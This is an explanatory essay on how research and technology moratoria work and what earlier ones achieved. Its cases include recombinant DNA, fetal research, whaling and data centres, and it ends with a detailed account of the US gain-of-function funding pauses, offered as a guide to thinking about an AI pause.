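# What temporary moratoria on research and technology have achieved, and what they suggest about an AI pause

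## What a moratorium is and how to judge one

A moratorium is a temporary stop on a specified activity, meant to end on a date, on a condition or by a later decision. The word comes from Roman law, where it meant a postponement of debts that the emperor granted by edict. It later came to cover the suspension of almost any activity, including commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica, nuclear tests and certain experiments with viruses. Most moratoria are more modest. Local governments routinely use them to delay building projects, and *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. Proposals to pause AI development would use the same tool, so the record of earlier moratoria is worth examining.

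Suppose a company asks a town board for permission to build a data centre on farmland, and the zoning code has no rule about data centres. If the board approves the project under the old code, any rules it writes afterwards will come too late to govern it. So the board adopts a moratorium, accepting no data centre applications for twelve months while it writes the missing rules. The New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), a guide for local officials, recommends moratoria for this situation. It cites an old court ruling that new zoning would otherwise be "like locking the stable after the horse is stolen", because owners race to build once they hear that it is coming.

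### Neighbouring ideas

The most cited study of the subject, *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), places a moratorium between consent and prohibition. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under limits, or stay forbidden. A ban has no intended end. If the town board permanently removed data centres from the uses its code allows, that would be a ban, even if a later board could repeal it.

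In practice, people blur the line between a moratorium and a ban, sometimes on purpose. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a background paper for the US bioethics commission that considered human cloning in 1997, Cook-Deegan warned that "moratorium" can mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example was Congress's restriction on federal money for embryo and fetal research, which was temporary only because the laws that carried it were temporary. Its sponsors wanted it to last. A moratorium can also become a ban without anyone intending it. Josh Horton points out in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposals for restricting solar geoengineering, that a moratorium is effectively a ban if the conditions for lifting it are undefined or impossible to meet.

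Regulation differs from both because it lets the activity continue. In 1989 the town of Clifton Park, New York, limited builders in one congested area to a fifth of a project's approved homes each year. That slowed construction without halting it, and New York courts have allowed such caps for far longer than they would allow a full stop, including 18 years in the town of Ramapo.

A funding pause is a moratorium in which a funder withholds money from an activity without making it illegal. The town, for example, could suspend tax breaks for data centres but still grant permits to anyone willing to build without the tax breaks.

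A moratorium can also be de facto, meaning that work stops because permits, rules or money are withheld, without a formal decision to stop it. A planning board, for example, might never put an application on its agenda. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for years before April 2004, yet its official position was that no moratorium had ever existed. Cook-Deegan describes an American case. Federal rules allowed public money for research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by an Ethics Advisory Board. In 1980 the board's budget went to a new bioethics commission and the board closed, so for more than a decade no application could get the required review. Because nobody had formally adopted this moratorium, it had no written conditions for ending.

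### Scope, actors and termination conditions

According to Herzog and Parson, anyone who openly adopts a moratorium has to specify what it covers, who adopts it and is bound by it, and when it ends.

A moratorium's scope is the activities it covers and the exemptions it grants. New York State's moratorium of July 2026, for example, pauses permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, while the state writes a regulatory framework (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). Towns commonly exempt owners whose plans already have approval, and often single-family houses. A developer may be able to avoid a size threshold by splitting one project into two smaller ones, but a moratorium with no threshold may stop a hospital's server room. A broad moratorium on research can also stop the studies that would show whether that research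 is dangerous.

A moratorium can be imposed on other people or adopted by the people it restricts. A town board that imposes one can enforce it by law. The molecular biologists who suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different species) in 1974 bound themselves, and a group that does this usually has little beyond the disapproval of colleagues to enforce the promise. Funders are somewhere in between, because they can't order anyone to stop, but a laboratory that depends on their grants will mostly do as they ask.

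A moratorium's termination condition can be a date, an external event, a decision procedure, or a combination of these. The town could end its moratorium twelve months after the vote, when a new electricity substation is completed, or when a majority of the board votes to lift it. It could also end it after twelve months or when the new code is adopted, whichever comes first. A date can arrive before the rules are ready, and an event may never happen. If lifting the moratorium requires a vote, whoever can block that vote can make the moratorium permanent. Unless the moratorium is legally binding, all of these conditions are closer to shared expectations than to commitments, because the people who apply them later may not be the people who wrote them.

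New York's courts give towns less freedom than this suggests. They require a fixed end date and evidence that the town is using the time. In 1974 a court struck down a moratorium that the town of Gardiner had renewed every year since 1968 while doing little planning. Another court rejected a moratorium of more than five years in the town of Stanford, even though the town had by then adopted a master plan and drafted its zoning ordinance. Judges have upheld moratoria of six months and a year, and once allowed a town 90 days beyond a two-year moratorium on wind farms because the subject was technical. No comparable judge checks whether a treaty body or a group of scientists is doing the work it promised.

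Herzog and Parson treat the studies, drafting and negotiation that go on during a moratorium as separate from the moratorium itself, and they attribute the outcome, good or bad, mostly to those processes. The moratorium provides only the setting and the time for them.

### Three purposes, three standards of success

Herzog and Parson found very little earlier research on moratoria. Most studies described a single case, none drew on more than two, and only three, including Cook-Deegan's, tried to generalise. They therefore assembled twelve cases of their own. Each moratorium had to have suspended a well-defined set of activities, and at least some of its supporters had to have intended the suspension to be conditional or limited in time. It also had to have taken effect, formally or de facto, since about the mid-twentieth century, and to have attracted serious debate and an adequate literature.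 Seven cases came from diplomacy: Antarctic territorial claims, Antarctic mining, nuclear testing, oil and gas reservoirs on the US–Mexico boundary, the dumping of radioactive waste at sea, whaling, and a class of trade complaints about intellectual property. The other five concerned science and technology: recombinant DNA, fetal research, human cloning, gain-of-function research on viruses, and genetically modified crops in Europe.

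Later work has not filled the gap. In *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences* (2018), Spivak, Cohen and Adashi are much more critical of moratoria. They think moratoria are often a hasty substitute for dialogue or time-limited oversight, but they too cover only one field.

Herzog and Parson sorted their twelve moratoria by purpose. People call for a risk-management moratorium when they think an activity may do serious harm that nobody yet understands or controls. A town might, for example, pause a data centre until it finds out how much water the centre will use and how it will affect the grid. The moratorium succeeds if the studies get done, controls follow from them, and people consider the eventual decision prudent. Those doing the activity may well support the moratorium, either because they share the worry or because they want to avoid harsher rules from outside. The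 standard example is the pause in recombinant DNA research, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines a year after stopping and went back to work.

A principled-conflict moratorium arises where some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its measurable effects. Some of the town's residents may believe that farmland should never become an industrial site, and no study of water use will change their minds. For them, a moratorium is a partial victory that they hope to turn into a ban. Success has no single measure, because any gain for the opponents is a loss for the activity's supporters. Herzog and Parson found only one pure example among the twelve cases, the de facto moratorium on fetal research. They argue persuasively that opponents strong enough to win alone would have obtained a ban, so those who settle for a moratorium have usually had to recruit allies who worry about risk.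 The coalition then commissions a risk assessment that cannot resolve its most committed members' objections. In the case of whaling, scientists repeatedly found that some species could sustain a hunt, but opponents did not soften their position.

The third type, the bargaining moratorium, supports a negotiation. Suppose the town and its neighbour share a limited electricity supply and are negotiating how to divide it. Each is tempted to approve a data centre first and claim the capacity, which would probably end the talks, so both agree to approve no data centres until they have a deal. All the parties are insiders, and the moratorium succeeds if they reach an agreement, or at least keep the peace until the dispute becomes less intense. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did the latter for territorial claims. It left existing claims as they were and ruled out new or larger ones while it is in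 force.

Seven of the twelve cases fit one type and the other five are mixtures. The mixtures are harder to judge because supporters of the same moratorium may want different things from it. If the town ends up excluding data centres for good, the residents who objected on principle will have got what they wanted, but a board member who only wanted good rules may think the moratorium failed.

### Four outcomes

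It helps, then, to record what followed a moratorium before asking whether it succeeded. Four outcomes cover most of the ground.

The first is a governance framework, which consists of standing rules and a body that applies them to approve, limit or refuse the activity. The town, for example, adopts its data centre chapter and the planning board uses it. A lapse occurs when a moratorium ends with no framework or ban to replace it, as when the twelve months run out with nothing drafted and the old code applies again. A lapse is not necessarily a failure, since a study may find nothing worth regulating. A lasting ban may come from a new decision or from a moratorium that never ends. Displacement occurs when a moratorium causes the activity to move to another place, funder, actor or legal route. The data centre is built in the next county, or, in Cook-Deegan's account, research on in vitro fertilisation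 moves to private clinics. A congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the federal government had lost its most direct means of influencing that research.

One moratorium can produce several of these outcomes at once. In July 2024 the town of Dryden, New York, adopted an 18-month moratorium after a proposal for a cryptocurrency and data-processing site. According to *New York Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of such measures, Dryden replaced it in February 2026 with a zoning law that carefully defines data centres but does not include them among the permitted uses. The outcome was therefore a set of rules and, apparently, a ban, as well as displacement if the developer has since built elsewhere. Outcomes can also change over time, and many recent ones were not yet known when the inventory closed. *Known gaps and limitations* (2026), its companion page, reports that about 130 of 223 US moratoria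 were still in their original term as of April 2026.

### Why it is hard to give a moratorium credit

To know what a moratorium caused, we would have to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The nearest substitute is a similar place that did not stop. Lansing, in the same county as Dryden, proposed a one-year moratorium in 2025 and withdrew it, and its zoning board later treated a planned data centre as a permitted use. The contrast between the two towns may not be the effect of Dryden's moratorium, because the Lansing project was planned for the site of a former coal plant, where existing zoning already allowed industry and research. A town willing to adopt a moratorium was also probably more likely to end up with a ban anyway. Comparing a town with its own past is unreliable too, because the rush to build before a moratorium begins inflates the "before" figure.

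Rules may also have been on their way already. In New York this is close to a legal requirement, since a town's moratorium is valid only if the town is working on its plan. The moratorium is then useful for keeping projects from going ahead before the rules are in place, but it doesn't deserve credit for the rules themselves.

Another difficulty is that activities with little commercial value are easier to stop. Cook-Deegan observed that in 1997 it was hard to think of an urgent medical reason to clone a human being, and that the same had been true a decade earlier of altering inherited genes. A moratorium on something few people want to do will be widely obeyed but may prevent almost nothing. Herzog and Parson make the related point that new activities have fewer established interests to disrupt. A rough check is whether applications surge in the week after a moratorium expires, which would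 suggest that it had been preventing some activity.

Finally, the cases that people study are the famous ones. Herzog and Parson sensibly required public debate and an adequate literature, but a moratorium that expired unnoticed would have neither, so quiet lapses are probably more common than their twelve cases suggest. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that states and companies held back from, describes a distortion in the opposite direction. People remember spectacular failures of arms control, he argues, but pay little attention to weapons and machines that nobody built, and later observers tend to assume these would never have worked. He also concedes that motives are hard to separate, since cost, bureaucratic infighting and fear of harm often all favour holding back. Sometimes there was no rule at all. By his account, investors in England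 avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out, so counting well-known successes and failures does not give a reliable success rate.

The main cases are gain-of-function research, geoengineering and deep-sea mining, with shorter ones on data centres, facial recognition, Antarctic mining, whaling and anti-satellite tests. They were chosen because they differ in who adopted the moratorium, whom it bound and how much money was at stake. The gain-of-function moratorium is the only biotechnology moratorium included, because it applied to research itself, was prompted by fear of a dangerous accident, and its outcome was still pending when Herzog and Parson wrote.

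## The main views of what moratoria achieve

People who have studied moratoria, or campaigned for or against them, disagree about what usually follows. Some think a moratorium gives governments time to write rules. Others think it is mostly for show, that it moves the activity somewhere worse, or that it becomes a permanent ban. The same person can hold several of these views about different moratoria, and Cook-Deegan's paper contains evidence for all four.

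### It buys time and stops everyone at once

The case for a moratorium as a way of managing risk rests on three premises. First, an activity could cause harm that nobody yet understands or controls. Second, the activity is growing, so every month without a moratorium makes the harm more likely or the eventual rules harder to impose. Third, no participant can solve the problem by stopping alone.

The last premise explains why anyone would want a moratorium instead of relying on individual caution. In early 1977, laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were racing to clone the insulin gene. A laboratory that paused alone to think about safety would have lost the race, and the public would have been hardly any safer because the other laboratories would have continued. If all the laboratories pause together, none falls behind.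 Herzog and Parson argue that a voluntary agreement can achieve this by coordinating people's choices and putting pressure on the reluctant, and that funders and regulators can add penalties.

Supporters of this view usually point to recombinant DNA, where rules soon followed the halt. Cook-Deegan recounts that in July 1974 a committee of biologists called for a halt to certain experiments and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. An international conference at Asilomar, California, discussed the hazards in February 1975. On the day it ended, a new NIH committee adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976. Cook-Deegan knows of no violation while the halt was voluntary.

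He also cites the moratorium of 1974, when Congress barred most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a new national commission had made recommendations. The commission allowed most of the research to continue under conditions, although many opponents of the research had expected a whitewash and many scientists had expected an overreaction. The government then wrote most of the commission's recommendations into federal regulations. A moratorium can evidently produce rules even when much of the opposition is moral.

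People who hold this view accept that time alone is not enough. Recombinant DNA was a favourable case because laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes. The guidelines could adapt existing methods, and researchers could keep improving those methods during the halt. A year's halt may achieve much less when nobody knows what a safe version of the activity would look like.

In *The Science and Politics of Moratoria*, Saleem Ali, an environmental scholar at the University of Delaware, proposes a test for whether a moratorium is needed. He asks what the alternatives to the activity are, how the risks compare, and whether any institution can monitor it and enforce rules. Ali signed a call for a moratorium on solar geoengineering but opposes one on deep-sea mining. Mining has an international authority and solar geoengineering has none, so he thinks a moratorium on mining is less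 necessary. The test is sensible, but the existence of an institution is weaker evidence against a moratorium than he suggests. In 1974 the NIH funded much of the relevant biology but had no rules for splicing genes.

### It is mostly for show

Sceptics point to the incentives of the people who adopt a moratorium. Announcing a stop relieves political pressure at once, which leaves them with less reason to finish writing rules, a slow process that makes enemies. If the activity was not yet worth much, those who agree to stop can look responsible while giving up little.

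The best comparative evidence comes from *Moratoria in international politics* (Lieberman, Gray and Groom, 2011), which studies the European Union's moratorium on genetically modified products and the international moratorium on commercial whaling. Formally, both postponed a decision until scientists had done more research. The paper concludes that in practice the European moratorium eased political tension while the EU faced pressure from member states over the environment and from the United States over trade, and that the whaling moratorium condemned killing whales as immoral. Both moratoria could serve these purposes even if the research never reached a conclusion.

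Herzog and Parson note that people in a contested field may support a moratorium even if they think the risk is small, because it heads off stricter rules and gives them time to calm the public. When President Clinton asked researchers in 1997 to refrain voluntarily from cloning human beings, the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, agreed. Its letter, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, gave moral reasons, including what cloning might do to the idea of a parent or a sister. Those reasons may well have been sincere, but the industry gave up little, because hardly anyone had a use for human cloning.

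When the US bioethics commission delivered its report that June, ETC Group, a campaigning organisation critical of biotechnology and then named RAFI, called the report's seemingly conservative implications "almost entirely illusory". The group complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to the safety of mother and embryo, and that it wanted the law to stop people only from starting pregnancies with cloned embryos.

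Scientists may also find moratoria attractive because, as Ali observes, supporting one looks neutral about what the research will show and can help bring in research money. A long list of scientists' signatures is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it looks, though their concern may still be justified.

Sceptics can even cite the recombinant DNA moratorium as evidence for their view. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. People at the time thought a law was inevitable, but none of the bills passed. Cook-Deegan gives several reasons, including lobbying by scientists and growing evidence that the hazards were small, but he thinks faith in scientific self-regulation was arguably the most important. On this reading, the main effect of the biologists' restraint was to help them avoid legislation.

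The guidelines probably did help to keep Congress away, but they were not just for show, because they also changed what researchers did in the laboratory. In early 1977, a researcher in a leading UCSF laboratory cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. He used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake at first. In March he destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, even though laboratories were racing to clone the gene.

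A moratorium can also be empty because the promised work never gets done. In 1985 Congress imposed a new moratorium on fetal research and set up its own bioethics committee, whose tasks included reviewing how much risk such research should be allowed to pose. The committee operated for eight months, never got to its assigned tasks, and lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report.

Sceptics may be too quick to treat symbolism as failure, though. If a moratorium's main benefit is to calm a dispute, it should be judged on whether it does so. Herzog and Parson suggest that the European moratorium helped to exhaust both sides until they were willing to compromise, and they point out that violence against genetically modified crops declined afterwards. Violent confrontations over whaling, by contrast, continued.

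### It sends the activity elsewhere

The displacement argument also depends on people still wanting the activity after the moratorium begins, and on someone outside its reach being able to supply it. That supplier must be less careful, or at least less closely supervised. If the worry is about an accident or dangerous knowledge, the consequences must also be able to spread back to the place that stopped.

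The clearest example comes from fertility medicine. Mitochondria, small structures inside cells, carry a few genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Some mutations in these genes cause fatal illnesses, which doctors can try to prevent by replacing the faulty mitochondria in the mother's egg with healthy ones from a donor. In *Preventing Mitochondrial Disease*, Adashi and Cohen (2018) discuss a single case in which a US-led team did this in Mexico to get around an American moratorium. The procedure may have been the first to prevent a mother from passing on Leigh syndrome, one of these illnesses. Adashi and Cohen question what a national moratorium can accomplish when patients increasingly cross borders for treatment.

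*Germline genome editing*, a paper on altering inherited genes, points out that an international moratorium would need some way to be effective, because each state controls its own territory. International agreement is also hard to reach. In United Nations talks on human cloning, every government that stated a position opposed cloning to produce children, but the talks produced no treaty because governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research.

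Lawmakers may even knowingly allow displacement within a country. According to Cook-Deegan, members of Congress who restricted federal money for embryo research knew that private centres would continue the work. That outcome is acceptable to people who object only to taxpayers funding the research, but not to those who want the research to be safe.

An activity that moves abroad does not necessarily move to less careful people. British law permits and regulates mitochondrial replacement, so an American couple who went there for treatment would have avoided the moratorium but still been treated under regulation. A country's rules can also apply to its researchers abroad. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, while his university was still reviewing his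 proposal, which it rejected the day after the last treatment. American rules on human subjects applied to him wherever he worked. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants and had to attach the investigators' report to his funding applications for three years. The punishment came too late to protect the two patients, but it gave other researchers a reason not to copy him.

Informal disapproval may spread further than law. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws on three case studies by the research group AI Impacts: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In all three, people held back from something very valuable, though none of the studies is about a moratorium as such. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines into use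 more than a month earlier, for example, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks that if a company had defied medical ethics and run its own trial, it might not have survived the reaction. He also thinks scientists can spread such norms internationally because their communities cross borders, although other norms stay local. France, for example, accepts nuclear power stations much more readily than Italy does.

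Korzekwa acknowledges the main weakness in his evidence, which is that a faster vaccine would have been worth a great deal to society, but it is unclear how much of that value Pfizer or Moderna could have captured. The cases may therefore show restraint by companies that had little to gain. In general, an activity is much more likely to move elsewhere if one company or family can capture most of the benefit. Couples who want a healthy child will pay to fly to Mexico, for example, but nobody had a comparable private reason to run a vaccine trial abroad.

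### It hardens into a ban

When the promised work never gets done, a moratorium with an end date will probably lapse, but one that lasts until someone acts will keep the activity forbidden. The fetal research moratorium of 1985 was the second kind. Its committee disappeared, and Cook-Deegan says the moratorium then became a ban, which lasted until Congress lifted it in 1993.

People who fear this outcome think a moratorium shifts the burden of persuading the government from an activity's opponents to its supporters, who may have little evidence to offer. Korzekwa describes how a moratorium can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would end it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but this is partly because opponents have prevented even small ones.

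A technology that people stop using can also look worse ten years later partly because they missed the chance to learn how to make it cheaper and safer. Until about 1970, according to Korzekwa, the cost of building nuclear plants fell by a roughly constant fraction each time capacity doubled. Then regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer small design changes, so they learned less about how to build plants cheaply and safely.

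Korzekwa points out that the public blames regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well. An official who lifts a moratorium therefore takes a personal risk and can expect little credit. This is a strong argument, but it applies to any system that requires permission, possibly including the time-limited oversight that Spivak and colleagues prefer to a hasty moratorium.

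A moratorium can also forbid things that its drafters never considered, as Cook-Deegan anticipated in 1997. Several countries had banned changes to inherited genes, with gene splicing in mind, when researchers proposed replacing mitochondria. The new technique changed what a daughter would pass on to her children, so it probably fell under many of the bans, although the usual objections hardly applied to it. It was very likely a crime under German law, and only parliament could change that. The American committee had said only that it would "not at present entertain" proposals to alter inherited genes, so it could change its policy with an announcement.

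The United States later lost that flexibility. By 2018 it had a statutory moratorium that included mitochondrial replacement, and Brown University (2018) reported that Adashi and Cohen wanted the public, doctors, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress to reconsider it. *Segmented innovation in the legalization of mitochondrial transfer* describes the American system as at a standstill, with minimal inquiry. Australia, by contrast, had been holding a public inquiry since 2018, and its House of Representatives passed a bill to legalise the technique in December 2021.

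However, the fear of a ban that nobody has argued for doesn't fit every lasting restriction. After Congress restored limits on federal money for embryo research in the mid-1990s, it had to renew them in each year's spending bill. Members argued bitterly over them on the floor, and an attempt to remove them failed in July 1996.

### Where the views part

These views rest on few cases. Lieberman, Gray and Groom use two, as does Ali. Korzekwa uses three. Cook-Deegan also refers to three efforts, although Herzog and Parson count his paper as a study of two cases. Adashi and Cohen discuss one. Herzog and Parson's twelve include both of Lieberman, Gray and Groom's cases and most of Cook-Deegan's, so adding up the studies would count some moratoria twice. The choice of field also affects the conclusion. Writers on fertility treatment see displacement because patients can travel, while writers on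 laboratory safety see cooperation because biologists depended on the same funders and cared about each other's opinions. The same four questions apply to cases from any field.

**Are rules written in time?** The best evidence that they are is that rules were in force before the activity resumed and that a body has used them to refuse or change a real project. It also matters whether drafting began before the moratorium. A committee that never reports is evidence against this view, as are rules that only approve what everyone was already doing.

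**Does the activity move?** Growth in another place is weak evidence that a moratorium pushed the activity there. The evidence is much stronger if the same people, money or equipment turn up elsewhere soon after the stop, as with the American team in Mexico. Showing that the activity moved to less careful hands also requires comparing the safeguards in the two places. If projects wait and then resume at home, the moratorium delayed them without displacing them. If they disappear everywhere, demand may have been weak to begin with.

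One can judge whether a moratorium ended as intended by comparing its termination condition with what happened. A moratorium has hardened into a ban if its condition has been met and it remains in force, or if the body that was supposed to lift it no longer exists. Renewal is harder to interpret. A legislature that extends a moratorium because a study is late is still using it as intended, but one that extends it every year without commissioning a study has probably adopted a ban. If nobody wrote down a condition, this comparison is impossible, and people who expect moratoria to become permanent can fairly count that as evidence for their view.

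**Do others join?** When others join a moratorium, this is strong evidence of its influence only if they could have continued the activity and had a reason to. A country with no whaling fleet gives up nothing by opposing whaling. The evidence is better if a competitor stops after the first party does, cites the first party's decision as a reason, and stays stopped when the activity becomes more profitable. A vote in an international body is not enough. The whaling moratorium that took effect in 1986 seemed to establish a norm against commercial whaling, but Bailey (2008) finds that the norm never became institutionalised, partly because it was ambiguous and partly because no community of experts formed to support it.

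## Did the gain-of-function funding pause produce rules?

In 2011 two laboratories, one in Wisconsin and one in the Netherlands, announced that they had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. Scientists call research that gives an organism new or stronger properties gain-of-function research. The teams wanted to learn how likely H5N1 was to start a human pandemic and which changes in wild viruses health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or somebody might use the published results to make a weapon. American and Dutch officials at first tried to limit what the teams could publish, but both papers appeared in 2012.

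In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop this work on H5N1 for 60 days. According to Herzog and Parson, they wanted time to explain the benefits of the research, to describe the safety measures already in place, and to let governments review their policies. The first two aims were about persuading other people. In March the researchers extended the pause indefinitely, and in January 2013 they announced that they would resume the work in countries that had approved guidelines.

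Critics thought the year had settled little. The risk assessment NIH had called for was still unfinished, and most countries, including the United States, had no specific rules for the research. The discussion had also been mainly among influenza researchers. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, wrote in *Nature* that many of them had "engaged in an academic exercise of self-justification". At the one meeting with a wider group, a former president of the Royal Society said that ending the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it. Herzog and Parson largely agree with the critics. In their account, the researchers treated unfounded public fear as the main problem and hoped a pause would calm it while they kept control.

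The critics were right about the process, but some rules did follow. In March 2012 the US government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern", research that somebody could directly misuse to cause harm. In February 2013, weeks after the researchers ended their pause, the health department adopted criteria for funding work that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Among other things, applicants had to show that no safer method could answer the same question. Researchers who depended on American money could not resume until the department adopted these criteria. But the criteria covered very few viruses, and the department that funded the research also judged it.

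### What the 2014 pause stopped

Three laboratory accidents reopened the dispute. In June 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC revealed that it had sent another government laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the accidents were unrelated to the H5N1 studies of 2011. But supporters of those studies had argued that good laboratories could contain dangerous viruses, and some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country had just failed to do so.

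On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) announced a funding pause on selected gain-of-function research. It was a risk-management moratorium, and this time the funder imposed it. A government Q&A issued that November defines "gain of function" as any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity (U.S. Government, 2014), which would include a great deal of ordinary microbiology. The pause was much narrower, covering only influenza and two coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease, SARS and MERS. It withheld new and continuing federal money from projects that "could be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful, or better at spreading among mammals through the air.

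NIH's notice to researchers, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, allowed them to keep characterising and testing naturally occurring strains unless they had reason to expect the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. NIH continued to accept applications for the paused kinds of work.

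The government could withhold only its own funding, so it asked everyone doing such work, "federally funded or not", to pause voluntarily, as Newsday reported at the time. Nobody had to reply or report whether they had complied.

The pause had no end date. It would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led the government to adopt a new policy on gain-of-function research, which officials expected to take about a year. This condition was clearer than many, because anyone could check whether the government had adopted a policy, but it did not require the policy to be good.

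NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause affected. Discover later reported 21, and Herzog and Parson put the number at about two dozen experiments. The figures probably differ because NIH kept identifying projects after the announcement. NIH then used the exception clause to release ten of the 21, five on influenza and five on MERS. That left roughly a dozen projects paused, in a field where most virologists never worked.

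A small number of projects can carry most of the risk, since one escaped virus could start a pandemic. But releasing nearly half of the paused projects suggests that the original scope was too wide, too vague, or both. Two microbiologists, Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, said so immediately in an editorial that complained of the pause's "vagueness and costs", while Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, defended it in the same journal. Much of the later trouble came from the phrase "reasonably anticipated", because someone had to predict an experiment's results to apply it.

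### Three years of deliberation

The government gave most of the work to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises federal agencies. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held two public meetings, and NIH paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits.

Gryphon's report, which was more than a thousand pages long, assessed how much worse an accident or theft would be with an altered virus than with its natural relatives. It gave no reliable estimate of the absolute chance of a pandemic, because nobody had good data on how often people in high-containment laboratories make mistakes. Its main conclusion was that most gain-of-function research added little to the risk of a pandemic, but a few kinds of change to a few viruses could add a lot.

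This helped narrow the argument but could not settle it. Knowing that an altered virus is several times worse than a natural one will not resolve a disagreement about whether a laboratory will have an accident once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand. Herzog and Parson, writing while the pause was still in force, thought that even critics of the research might be too confident in calculated risks, since safety lapses and deliberate misuse are so hard to quantify.

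The advisory board reported in May 2016. It agreed that only a small subset of the research, which it called "gain-of-function research of concern", needed extra oversight. These were experiments likely to produce a pathogen that was highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of spreading uncontrollably among people. The board wanted federal officials to review such proposals before funding them, and said that some research should not go ahead because its benefits could not justify its risks. It also urged the government to find ways to oversee the work regardless of who paid for it.

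In January 2017, less than two weeks before President Obama left office, the White House turned most of this advice into guidance for federal agencies. An agency that adopted a review process matching the guidance could end its own pause. The guidance covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic, not only the three kinds of virus named in 2014. It did not cover privately funded research, which the White House could not regulate through guidance.

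The health department took another eleven months to adopt its version. On 19 December 2017 it published a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO), and NIH lifted the pause the same day. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) gives the new framework as the reason. The pause had lasted three years and two months, more than three times as long as officials had predicted, but unlike most of the moratoria in Herzog and Parson's collection, it ended in the way they had said it would.

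### A review that few projects reached

P3CO added a step to the ordinary grant process. After scientific reviewers judged a proposal good enough to fund, staff at the funding agency, usually part of NIH, asked whether they could reasonably anticipate that the project would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that was likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, and that someone had made more transmissible or virulent. If so, the agency sent the proposal up to the health department's group of officials and experts.

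This group applied eight criteria, including whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, whether the expected benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the question equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely and respond to an accident. The group could recommend funding the project, funding it with changes, or refusing it, but the funding agency made the final decision.

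By early 2023 the group had reviewed three projects. In 2018 it approved two on influenza, from the two laboratories whose results had started the dispute in 2011. The government did not announce these approvals, and the public learned of them in February 2019 from a report in *Science*. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that officials had weighed the risk of a pandemic without publishing their reasoning or saying who had taken part.

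Three projects in five years could mean that P3CO was working well. The research was rare to begin with, and some scientists may have redesigned or dropped proposals to avoid the review, which the count would not show. The low count could also mean that dangerous projects never reached the group. The people who decided whether to refer a proposal worked for the agency that wanted to fund it, and outsiders could not see the proposals they did not refer.

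Both main official reviews leaned towards the less flattering explanation. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the health department had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Officials could therefore disagree about whether to refer the same proposal, and the department could not be sure it was being sent every proposal it should review. Two months later, the advisory board reported that the definition was too narrow. A pathogen that spreads very easily but kills only a modest share of the people it infects could still cause a disaster, yet it might not count as "highly virulent". The board recommended including such pathogens, removing the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development, and making the reviews more open.

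The pause produced a governance framework that officials applied to real projects. The review group attached extra reporting requirements to the influenza grants it approved, although there is no public sign that it ever turned a project down. But the health department had been using similar criteria for H5N1 since 2013, and it had issued a broader policy on dual-use research a few weeks before the pause began, so officials would probably have kept adding to these rules anyway. The pause deserves more credit for extending them to other pathogens and for keeping roughly a dozen projects from going ahead in the meantime. It probably also sped up work on the rules a little, because NIH could not fund the research again until the health department had finished them.

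### The second pause

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that addressed much of the criticism. It merged the separate rules on dual-use research and on enhanced pathogens, lowered the threshold for what counted as dangerous, and made researchers and their institutions responsible for the first check for risky work. Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

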